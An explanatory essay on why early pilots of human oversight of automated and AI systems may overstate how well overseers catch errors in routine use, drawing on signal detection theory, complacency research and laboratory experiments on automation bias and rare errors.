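# Why early trials of human oversight may overstate how well it works later

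## What human oversight is and how a pilot differs from routine use

Human oversight of an automated system means a person checks what the system produces or does and can correct, reject or stop it. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices, software companies and online platforms use it as a safeguard. Organisations often start with a pilot, a limited and temporary deployment to test whether the arrangement works. If the pilot goes well, the arrangement may stay in place for years. Over that time, the people doing the checking and the conditions they work in may become quite different from those in the pilot.

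Stanford Medicine (2024) described a five-week pilot in July and August 2023 in which a language model (software that generates text) drafted replies to patients' messages for 162 primary care and gastroenterology clinicians. Each draft appeared in the clinician's inbox, and the clinician reviewed it, edited it where necessary and sent it. *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results*, a later trade-press article in Applied Radiology about a different tool, lists message drafting among the AI features already in use at Stanford, so clinicians kept using it after the pilot. Review matters because a polished draft can miss something important. Patient Care Online (2026) reported a case in which a draft suggested dietary changes to a 32-year-old woman who was taking acid reflux medication and had persistent nausea. The physician asked whether she might be pregnant.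 A hospital that knows how often its clinicians catch such drafts early in a pilot does not yet know how often they will do so after years of routine use.

### The terms

Gaube, Langer and some twenty other researchers drew up a definition of human oversight after a seminar in 2025. Their paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), describes it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its processes, outputs or context of use create a risk. Both monitoring and intervention are necessary, so a person who notices errors but lacks the authority to stop them is not overseeing the system, nor is a person who has a stop button but no way of knowing when to press it.

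Human oversight varies in how closely the person follows the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The worry about pilots applies mostly to people in or on the loop, who face one case after another.

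Oversight quality consists of how often the overseer catches the system's errors and how often they wrongly reject correct outputs. This definition is narrower than some official ones. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, calls oversight effective only if fairness and accountability also improve. But an overseer who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones is unlikely to achieve those wider aims, and the two rates can at least be measured.

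Routine use is the period after the pilot, with ordinary staffing, budget and workload and no study team present. An overseer's behaviour can change between the pilot and routine use for several reasons. A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that occurs because a tool or task is new and fades as it becomes familiar. An observation effect, often called the Hawthorne effect, is a change that comes from knowing one is being studied. A clinician might read drafts closely in July because the tool is interesting or because a research team will look at the edits, and either reason could be gone by the following spring.

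Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal or request, such as a warning box that appears forty times a day. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after it has performed well. Recalibration is a justified change in how much an overseer checks, based on evidence about the system's reliability.

Complacency and recalibration are easy to confuse because a person may appear to check less in both cases. Suppose a clinician has read several hundred drafts about appointment times without finding a mistake. If she now skims those but still reads every draft about a new symptom slowly, she has recalibrated. If she skims the symptom drafts too, she has probably become complacent. A log of how many seconds she spends on each draft may not distinguish the two.

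### Why two rates, and why the logs do not contain them

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and three overseers each review the whole batch. The names in brackets come from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies judgments based on noisy evidence. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) sets out the four categories. The "signal" to detect is an error by the system, so approving a good output is called a "correct rejection".

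| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (hits), of 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs approved (misses), of 20 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Correct outputs rejected (false alarms), of 980 | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| Correct outputs approved (correct rejections), of 980 | 956 | 944 | 980 |
| **Errors caught** | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| **Correct outputs wrongly rejected** | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0% |
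| Approval rate | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Verdicts that were right | 97.2% | 94.8% | 98.0% |

Overseers A and B both reject 40 outputs and approve 960. In the system's log they look the same, yet A lets 4 errors through and B lets through 16. A rejection of this kind is an override, meaning a decision by the human to reject the system's alert or recommendation. The override rate is a blend of both components of quality:

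override rate = (error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of outputs that are correct × share of those wrongly rejected)

An override rate alone doesn't show how many errors an overseer catches. If the machine's error rate is 2%, an override rate of 4% could come from an overseer who catches every error and wrongly rejects 2.0% of the correct outputs, or from one who catches no errors and wrongly rejects 4.1% of the correct outputs. The approval rate has the same weakness because it is 100% minus the override rate. So does the agreement rate (how often the person's final answer matches the machine's), because it includes cases where the person agrees with the machine's mistakes.

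Changes in the override rate over time are just as hard to interpret, because the same change can have different causes. Suppose the log shows overseer A's overrides falling from 40 per 1,000 outputs to 20. If A still catches 16 errors and now wrongly rejects only 4 correct outputs, oversight has improved. If A now catches only 4 errors and wrongly rejects 16 correct outputs, it has become much worse. The vendor may also have fixed the system, leaving less to reject.

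Overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem, as the last row of the table shows. Overseer C approves everything, and so catches no bad outputs, but still has the highest share of right verdicts because 98% of the outputs were fine. The entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that accuracy depends both on how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart and on how cautious the person is about saying yes.

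Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who oversee AI. It treats ability and caution as separate quantities. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the evidence a person typically perceives when an error is present and when it is absent. The criterion is the amount of evidence the person demands before rejecting. If both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width, then

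*d′* = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs wrongly rejected)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Overseer A's *d′* is about 2.8. Now imagine that A becomes more reluctant to reject anything, perhaps because each rejection means a form to fill in, and the catch rate drops to 50%. With *d′* unchanged, the wrongful rejection rate drops too, to about 0.25%. A then catches 10 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects 2 or 3 of the 980 correct outputs. Six more errors get through although A is exactly as good at spotting them as before, and an organisation that responded with more training in error-spotting would be treating the wrong problem.

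All of these calculations require knowing which 20 outputs were wrong. The overseer's own verdicts cannot establish this, so evaluators need an independent check, such as a second expert review or deliberately planted errors.

### Reviewing an output and responding to an alert

Research on human oversight covers two quite different arrangements. In one, a machine writes a reply, report or program, and a person reviews it and decides whether to approve it. Stanford's message drafting is an example.

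In the other, the person makes the decision and the machine provides an alert or advice. For example, a prescribing system warns a doctor that two drugs interact badly, or a judge sees a risk score. The EDPS describes a Polish case that ran from 2014 to 2019, in which an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Employment service advisers were allowed to override its classification.

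The same override rate can reflect good judgment about alerts but poor judgment about drafts. If 900 of 1,000 drug warnings are irrelevant to the patient, a doctor who overrides exactly those 900 has made no mistakes, whereas a clinician who rejected 900 of 1,000 mostly sound drafts would be wasting everyone's time. The two rates still apply to alerts, but "catching an error" means dismissing a false warning, and a "wrongful rejection" means dismissing a true one, which in a hospital could be the more dangerous mistake.

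A tally of how doctors respond to alerts also misses some failures, because it includes only the cases in which the system gave an alert. If the system doesn't flag a dangerous prescription, and the doctor has come to rely on it, the failure won't appear in the tally. Someone who reviews every draft is at least shown each error.

### Two directions of change

After a pilot, overseers can drift towards accepting nearly everything, which is a move from A to C in the table. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. Overseers can also start ignoring the tool and return to their old habits. For example, the clinician deletes the draft unread and types her own reply, or the doctor closes each warning before reading it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a trade-off between automation bias and people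 doing everything themselves as a main concern of research on overseeing automation.

A pilot measures how well a person and a tool work together. Its results can mislead if people later drift into accepting everything the tool produces, which leaves the organisation relying on the tool alone, or into ignoring it, which leaves the organisation relying on the person alone while still paying for the tool. If the organisation adopted the arrangement because the combination outperformed both, that reason no longer applies.

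An average override rate can hide both drifts at once. If 96% of clinicians send every draft untouched, 4% reject every draft on principle, and they all handle the same number of messages, the hospital's override rate is 4%. Overseer A, who was doing a decent job, had the same rate.

Overseers can reasonably accept more of a system's outputs if it has improved, or ignore a tool that is mostly wrong. They may also learn a system's typical mistakes and get better at finding them, in which case the pilot understated how well oversight would work.

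### What usually differs between a pilot and routine use

HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's central guidance on evaluation, describes pilots as a way to test a policy's design, implementation and outcomes "in a controlled environment at a smaller scale" to inform a broader initiative. The control and small scale that make a pilot informative disappear when it ends. Under the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, evaluators must consider whether early findings will hold at full scale, and over time as the system evolves and its users change their behaviour.

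European law contains the same mismatch of time scales. The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* concerns "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of an AI system outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Under Article 60 (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* page), such a test may last six months and be extended once by another six. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system for as long as it is in use. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest that regulators could have overseers monitor a system for a set time and count what they catch. The paper leaves open how often to repeat such a test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

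Public health researchers have catalogued the differences between pilots and what follows them more systematically than anyone in AI. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, compared pilots of childhood obesity programmes with later, larger trials of the same programmes. Their list of features that may not survive the transition includes who delivers the programme, how much support they get, how intensive it is, how long it lasts, whom it serves, where it happens and how researchers measure the outcome. Adapted to human oversight, the list looks roughly like this:

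- Pilots often run on volunteers, who tend to be curious about the tool or confident with it. In routine use everyone in the department has to take part, including people who never wanted it.
- The project team trains pilot participants in person and answers their questions the same day. Later recruits may get a slide deck, or a colleague's shortcuts.
- A pilot may have extra staff, or protected time for checking. Ordinary budgets rarely pay for either.
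- Workload is lighter, or at least managers watch it. Once the tool is supposed to save time, they may raise the number of cases per person to collect the saving.
- Senior managers follow a pilot closely and want to hear about errors. Two years on, their attention is on the next project.
- The case mix is narrower, because organisers pick suitable departments and may leave out the awkward cases. Routine use brings in everything, and the system itself may have changed too.
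- The duration is short. At 20 errors per 1,000 outputs, an overseer who reviews 500 outputs during a pilot meets about ten errors, which is very little experience of the system failing, and very little data on how that person responds.
- Observers are present, and participants know that someone will read the results.

Such differences come from ordinary pressures. In *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024) looked at programmes on smoking, alcohol, violence and sexual health. They point to tight budgets, short research timelines and the need for a convincing early result to win funding for the next stage. A hospital or software company piloting an AI tool probably faces similar pressures, although a purchasing decision, rather than a grant, depends on the result.

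An organisation can choose to keep some of the conditions on the list after the pilot. It can go on paying for the extra staff and protected time if it thinks they made the difference, but it can't stop the tool from becoming familiar.

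## Why oversight might be better in a pilot: the theory

Some of a pilot's advantages end on a particular date, when the researchers leave and the project budget closes. Others fade as each reviewer works through more cases, whether or not the pilot has ended. The timing of a decline is therefore a clue to its cause. This helps in choosing a remedy, because hiring more people could make up for lost staff but wouldn't cure boredom, which might call for a redesigned screen instead.

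### What ends with the project

According to *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014), the usual explanation of the observation effect is that people who know they are being studied form a view of what the researchers hope to see and tend to change their behaviour to match. In a pilot of human oversight, reviewers can easily guess what the researchers hope to see, because the pilot tests whether reviewers find errors. Reviewers are therefore likely to look harder and to reject outputs when in doubt. They would catch more errors, but would probably also reject more good outputs.

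The effect of being observed may be modest. McCambridge and colleagues found 19 studies that set out to measure it, all but one in the health sciences. Pooling eight studies of people under observation gave an odds ratio of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.41), enough to raise a checking rate of 50% to about 55%. The results varied widely with the task, and only two of the 19 studies showed an effect lasting beyond six months. If observation explains a pilot's good results, everyone's performance should fall on the same date, within weeks of the observers leaving.

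Being observed can also keep people from drifting the opposite way and ignoring the tool. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

A pilot can also lose its staff and money on a particular date. Economists who study the expansion of social programmes call the loss of effect between trial and full scale a "voltage drop". List (2026), in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs*, attributes it partly to falling quality on the supply side and to costs that rise as a programme grows. A hospital might find ten excellent reviewers for a pilot but struggle to find the next hundred. If this is the cause, oversight should suddenly get worse when the budget or caseload changes, then stay level until the next cut. List cites an estimate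 that 50 to 90% of results weaken at scale, across fields from software to medicine, but his own case is preschool education and the estimate is not specific to oversight.

### What wears away with use

Early activity with a new tool can look like diligence. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe a Microsoft experiment that replaced a button for Outlook.com on a news page with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly day by day. The researchers believe users had clicked in confusion, expecting the button to open Outlook.com as before. Similarly, a reviewer who opens every source link in the first week may be checking the sources or just finding out what the links do. If the extra activity comes from novelty, it should fall quickly after each person's first use and soon level off. Someone who joins in the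 second year would show the same early activity and decline, long after the observers have gone.

As people habituate to a repeated warning, their response usually falls steeply at first and then flattens. The fall depends more on the number of repetitions than on elapsed time. People can habituate without learning anything about whether the warnings are right, so their response weakens to true warnings as well as false ones.

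Learning that a system is reliable is different, because it involves evidence. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier reviews which found that higher accuracy strengthens users' trust, making them more likely to accept the errors that remain.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), an influential paper by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats complacency as a problem of attention. People with several tasks have to divide limited attention among them, and a system that keeps performing well gives them little reason to check it. They shift their attention to tasks that visibly need it. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they check the system even less next time. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

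On this account, complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with monitoring. A pilot that sets aside time for checking removes that competition, so complacency is less likely to appear. After the pilot, oversight should decline as the system continues to perform well, and faster where reviewers are busy with other work.

If the system improves, its errors also become harder to notice, partly because the operator gets bored. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

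But even a perfectly attentive reviewer would catch a smaller share of errors if errors became rarer. When nearly all outputs are correct, a doubtful-looking one is more likely to be fine, so the reviewer should demand more evidence before rejecting it. In the earlier example, overseer A caught 80% of errors and wrongly rejected 2.4% of correct outputs when the error rate was 2%. If the error rate fell to 0.2% and A adjusted optimally, signal detection theory predicts that A would catch about 51% of errors and wrongly reject about 0.25% of correct outputs. The number of missed errors would still fall, from 4 per 1,000 outputs to about 1.

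Loss of skill is slower. Bainbridge, writing about process plants and aircraft, noted that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring an automated process may therefore have become inexperienced at running it. Bainbridge feared that the automated systems of her time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run the plant by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Similarly, a clinician piloting a drafting tool was writing her own replies a month ago, while her successor in five years may never have done so regularly.

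*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) presents a related formal model of people learning with an AI assistant. In the model, every check adds a memory trace of equal weight, so an assistant that discourages checking may leave its user knowing less. If skill loss matters, oversight should get worse over months or years and drop further as experienced staff leave. The decline should be largest for difficult errors that take independent knowledge of the job to catch.

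### Selection, which needs no decline at all

The selection of who takes part can make a pilot overstate later performance even if no participant changes. *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) separates the properties of a trial's population from those of its situation. Selection is about the population, while everything above concerns the situation or how people respond to it.

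Suppose the 10 volunteers in a pilot catch 80% of errors, and the 40 colleagues who join afterwards catch 60%. If everyone has the same workload, the department's average falls from 80% to 64% even though no one's performance has changed.

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured this kind of problem across 111 randomised trials of a programme that mailed American households a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. Predictions from the first ten sites overstated the average saving at the next 101 by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. For scale, press reports put the saving at about 2%. Utilities in more environmentalist areas had signed up earlier, and their customers responded more. Many utilities had also started with their heaviest energy users, who had more to save.

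Hospitals also select themselves into trials. Allcott describes two trials in the 1990s of an operation on the carotid artery. The trials admitted only surgeons and institutions with experience and low mortality. After they succeeded, use of the operation nearly doubled, but mortality was significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Selection can also make a pilot understate the benefits, because an innovative organisation that volunteers may already have made most of the easy improvements, leaving the new arrangement less to add.

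Luck affects which pilots are expanded in much the same way. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 60% and the pilot contains ten errors, the reviewer will catch eight or more about 17% of the time. An organisation that expands only pilots with a catch rate of at least 80% will tend to expand the lucky ones, and later results will be worse even if the reviewers are just as good as before.

| Mechanism | Expected course after the pilot | What should bring performance back |
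|---|---|---|
| Observation | Falls within weeks of the observers leaving, for everyone at once | Renewed observation |
| Loss of staff and money | Steps down when budgets or caseloads change | Restored time and staff |
| Novelty | Falls quickly from each person's first use, then levels off | A new tool, for a while |
| Habituation | Falls with each repetition, steeply at first | A break, or a signal that looks different |
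| Learned reliability | Falls over a run of good performance, faster under load | An error the reviewer notices |
| Rarer errors | Catch rate falls as the system improves | More frequent errors |
| Loss of skill | Falls over months or years, and as experienced staff leave | Practice without the tool |
| Selection | Stays level at pilot sites and is lower elsewhere | Nothing, since no one has declined |

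### A reviewer who checks 80 cases and stops after 91

A simple rule shows how a careful person can look excellent throughout a pilot and stop checking soon afterwards. The reviewer checks an output when

perceived error probability × harm × chance of detection > cost of checking

Suppose an undetected error causes 250 minutes of work later, a check finds 80% of errors, and each check takes 2 minutes. If the probability of an error is 1%, a check saves an expected 0.01 × 250 × 0.8 = 2 minutes, which equals the time it takes. Below 1%, checking takes more time than it is expected to save.

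The reviewer begins by expecting 10% of outputs to be wrong. Statisticians can represent that expectation as a Beta(1,9) distribution, which carries about as much weight as having already seen ten cases, one of them bad. After *n* more cases without an error, the perceived error probability is

1 ÷ (10 + *n*)

It falls to 2% after 40 clean cases, 1.1% after 80 and exactly 1% after 90, then drops just below 1% after 91. A pilot with 80 cases per reviewer therefore finds that every reviewer checks every case. The reviewer stops checking after 11 more clean cases, even though the tool, the workload and the reviewer's way of thinking haven't changed.

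Whether it is a mistake to stop checking depends on the system's true error rate. If the rate is 0.1%, nearly every reviewer will stop at the first opportunity, and will be right to. Now suppose it is 2%, which makes checking always worthwhile. Reviewers miss a fifth of the errors even when they check, and a missed error looks to them like a clean case. About 23% of reviewers will reach 91 cases without finding an error. Each error a reviewer finds postpones the stopping point by 100 cases, but some reviewers will later go long enough without finding another, and about 39% of all reviewers eventually stop. The average catch rate falls from 80% in the pilot to roughly 49%.

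Real reviewers don't stop checking at a precise threshold, and they start with different beliefs. A reviewer who expects the same 10% error rate but holds that belief twice as firmly, as a Beta(2,18) distribution, keeps checking for just over 180 error-free cases. Across a department, the average level of checking would probably decline gradually.

The rule also covers the other mechanisms. If a heavier workload doubles the burden of checking, the threshold rises to 2%, and the reviewer stops checking after just over 40 clean cases. A reviewer who found no errors in an 80-case pilot would then stop on the day the protected time ends. Losing enough skill to halve the chance of detecting an error has the same effect. If the harm is twice as great, the reviewer keeps checking for just over 190 clean cases.

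*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) develops a fuller model in which a worker chooses how long to check, and tests it on a language model reviewing AI-written briefs against company filings. When told the true error rate, the AI reviewer checked either everything or nothing, switching near the break-even point implied by the costs in its instructions. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People given the same numbers might not follow this pattern as closely.

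### Why checking doesn't restart

A reviewer who stops checking also stops learning how often errors occur. Suppose a software update raises the error rate to 10% the following month. The reviewer has no reason to notice, because errors look the same as good work until someone checks. Someone else has to reveal the problem, such as a patient who complains or a colleague who finds a mistake, and in many jobs the errors affect other people months later.

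The problem gets worse if the reviewer counts unchecked outputs as successes. One reported error just after the 91st case would raise the perceived error probability to about 2% and restart checking. After another 400 outputs accepted unchecked, the perceived probability would have fallen to 0.2%, and it would take five reported errors in quick succession to raise it back above 1%.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose between working alone, accepting an AI's answer and verifying it. Only verifying shows them how reliable the AI really is. Accepting an answer unchecked gives them weaker evidence, which is biased in the AI's favor. When people can also see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, they find it more attractive to do the same. Checking collapses, and the simulation's measure of overreliance, which weights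 unchecked use by how wrong the answers were, rises from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making verification visible to colleagues reverses the collapse. If offices work at all like this, checking may sustain itself for a while in a pilot where everyone visibly checks, then collapse quite quickly once a few people stop.

Missing feedback can also keep people from trusting a good system. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a professional who supervises a machine and learns whether it was right only after acting on a case. A doctor who orders a biopsy finds out whether the patient had cancer, but a doctor who decides against one may never learn whether the machine was right. Under some conditions, the doctor ends up wrongly believing that the machine is better. Under others, the doctor never determines which is better and keeps overruling the machine regularly. A summary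 from the professors' business school, ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, stresses that such overruling can look like an inherent mistrust of machines when the cause is a lack of opportunities to learn.

### Why oversight might improve instead

Early use is often clumsy because reviewers don't yet know where to find the tool's sources or which mistakes it tends to make. They may also reject good outputs because the wording is unfamiliar. Researchers who run online experiments use "primacy effect" for an effect that grows as people adopt a change, the reverse of a novelty effect. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that a short experiment will underestimate the long-run benefit when there is a primacy effect, just as it overestimates the benefit when there is a novelty effect.

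Experience can improve both components of oversight quality. A reviewer who learns that a drafting tool handles appointments well but overlooks pregnancy knows where to look, and so is more likely to detect errors and can check faster. In the numerical example, cutting a check from 2 minutes to 1 means the reviewer keeps checking through 190 clean cases instead of 90. Wrongful rejections may also fall with experience. Romeo and Conti note that a system's first failure can severely damage trust, so reviewers who see an error in the first week of a pilot may reject too much for the rest of it. They also report that experience may reduce overreliance without eliminating it.

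Part of Bainbridge's argument also supports this. Frequent alarms give operators a lot of practice thinking about the process, so operators of a mediocre system may become better overseers over time. Operators of the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may therefore need the most training.

Oversight can also improve before it declines. A department might get better at reviewing during the first two months, as people learn the tool, and then get worse over the next two years as errors become rare. An evaluator who compared the first week with the third month would conclude that oversight improves with use.

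### Telling recalibration from complacency

In Lijo's main example, checking isn't worth the time when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. A worker who checks for exactly as long as is worthwhile will catch about 92% of errors if 10% of drafts are wrong, and about 58% if 2% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from a falling catch rate that workers have become complacent without also knowing how often the system errs and how much harm an error does.

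The most useful evidence for telling recalibration from complacency or habituation is an independent audit of the outputs, sorted by type of case. Reviewers who have recalibrated should check less where the audit finds few errors or little harm, and keep checking elsewhere. If checking falls equally across all types of case, that suggests complacency or habituation. Reviewers who have recalibrated should also start checking again after the system gets worse or they learn of a serious error, whereas complacent reviewers may carry on as before. This comparison is fair only if the reviewers know about the problem, since even a rational reviewer cannot respond to a change nobody has reported.

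Workload is less useful for telling the two explanations apart. Parasuraman and Manzey's theory implies that checking will get worse when other tasks compete for attention, but a rational reviewer with less time would also check less. The difference should be in which checks are dropped first. A recalibrating reviewer starts with those that have the smallest expected benefit, and drifting attention is unlikely to follow that order.

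The reviewer also needs enough evidence to justify the change. After 91 clean cases, the reviewer in the numerical example has a best estimate of the error rate just under 1%, but the same Beta distribution still gives a 37% chance that the true rate is above 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean cases, according to a standard formula that Lijo applies to AI drafts, and all of them would have to be checked by someone who would have found the errors. The simple rule stops much earlier because it counts only how a check helps with the current output, and leaves out what the reviewer would learn about the system.

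Stopping checks too early also tends to lose more time than stopping too late. In Lijo's model, when errors are common enough that even an overtrusting worker still does some checking, overestimating a system's reliability tenfold adds 33.5 minutes per task in the main example, including the time later lost to errors. Underestimating it tenfold adds 7 minutes.

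## Laboratory experiments on attention, novelty and repeated approval

In a laboratory, researchers decide in advance which of a machine's outputs will be wrong, so they know exactly how many errors each person caught. They can also give randomly chosen groups different experiences of the same machine, which helps separate causes that occur together in a workplace. But the experiments below lasted hours at most, so they can't detect a decline that takes a year.

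### Constant automation and divided attention

The first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer by hand and manage fuel over four 30-minute sessions while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. Participants also had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The 
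share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of how the routine behaved, and the gap disappeared. This fits the divided-attention theory of complacency. A pilot trial that sets aside time for checking resembles this single-task condition.

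The experiment suggests that people watch a machine less closely when its reliability stays constant. If so, a tool that engineers are still adjusting during a pilot may keep reviewers more alert than the settled version they use afterwards. The experiment compared steady with varying reliability, so it doesn't show that people watch a more reliable machine less closely.

### One early failure and twenty successes

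In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. The student could open the relevant gauges to check the diagnosis before ordering a repair. The experimenters told all the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

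In the first of two experiments, 42 students worked with an aid and 14 without one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without it identified the same fault correctly. Versions of the aid ranged from naming the fault to carrying out the whole repair, but the number of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between them.

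Eleven of the 18 had opened all the gauges needed to detect the aid's error. They spent about as long on each gauge as they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error looked longer. Manzey and his co-authors call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An organisation that judged oversight by whether reviewers opened the source documents would count reviewers like these 11 students as diligent.

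Some of the decline in checking was harmless. As the session went on, students opened fewer of the gauges that were useful but not essential, but they kept opening about 93% of the essential ones. They had learned which checks mattered, which is closer to recalibration than to complacency. However, they skipped more of the essential steps when a fault took a lot of work to verify, especially if their version of the aid carried out the repairs.

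The students whose aid carried out repairs may also have lost some skill. After two hours with it, they were slightly worse at keeping the system stable by hand than at the start, while students with the simpler aids had improved. The students showed no such loss in diagnosis, which they could all still practise by checking the aid.

The second experiment tested how experience with the aid affects checking. It put 88 students into four equal groups. Two groups saw 5 correct diagnoses before a critical wrong one, and the other two saw 20. In each pair, one group had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students accepted the critical wrong diagnosis.

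| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing an early failure made students much less likely to accept the critical diagnosis. Only 2 of the 44 who had seen one accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. A longer run of success made no significant difference, with 6 of 44 students accepting the diagnosis after 5 successes and 5 of 44 after 20. The experimenters had expected it to matter, and the result is evidence against the idea that every additional success weakens oversight. But the test was short. The reviewer in the earlier numerical example keeps checking for 90 clean cases, so 20 would not have changed that reviewer's behaviour either.

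The early failure affected students' behaviour for longer than it affected their opinion of the aid. Their stated trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed high even then. They opened 97% of the essential gauges on average, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure.

In their earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Here a warning also failed to prevent it, but experiencing a failure directly did reduce it. If the same holds at work, a pilot in which the system makes an obvious mistake in the first week could make reviewers unusually careful. Colleagues who join later and have only heard that the system can fail may be less careful from their first day.

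These experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because they had few participants and the share of people who accept a wrong diagnosis varies widely between experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with a similar task in which that share was 21% and 75%.

### When errors become rare

Errors are often rarer in routine work than in a laboratory. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, whereas the standard laboratory search task has a target in half its trials. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a mock baggage-screening task, cutting the proportion of trials with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according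 to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Researchers have since repeated the finding many times. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. This shift in their criterion had a standardised effect of 1.8, which is very large. Their ability to tell targets from other items, *d′*, did not change reliably. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern for a reviewer whose system has improved.

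The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, a possible sign of publication bias. The effect also doesn't appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. But expertise can't be counted on to prevent the effect, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

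When errors are rare, a pilot may include planted ones to get enough data, but these may also change how well reviewers detect errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays in which the T was much more common, with feedback after each, raised detection on the ordinary displays without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Planted errors could therefore make reviewers better at finding errors of the same kind during a pilot, and their catch rate could fall when the planting stops.

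Other experiments have found a shift in the opposite direction. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare after the first 200 trials, people began to call purple dots blue. Neither warning them about the change nor paying them to be consistent removed the effect.

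In the experiment closest to human oversight, participants acted as an ethics board reviewing 240 research proposals. After 96 proposals, the experimenters made unethical ones rarer for some participants. Those participants became more likely to reject ethically ambiguous proposals, while participants who saw a stable mix did not. A reviewer who behaved this way would reject more borderline outputs as an AI system improved. The override rate might then hold steady, and managers could mistake a growing number of wrongful rejections for continued vigilance.

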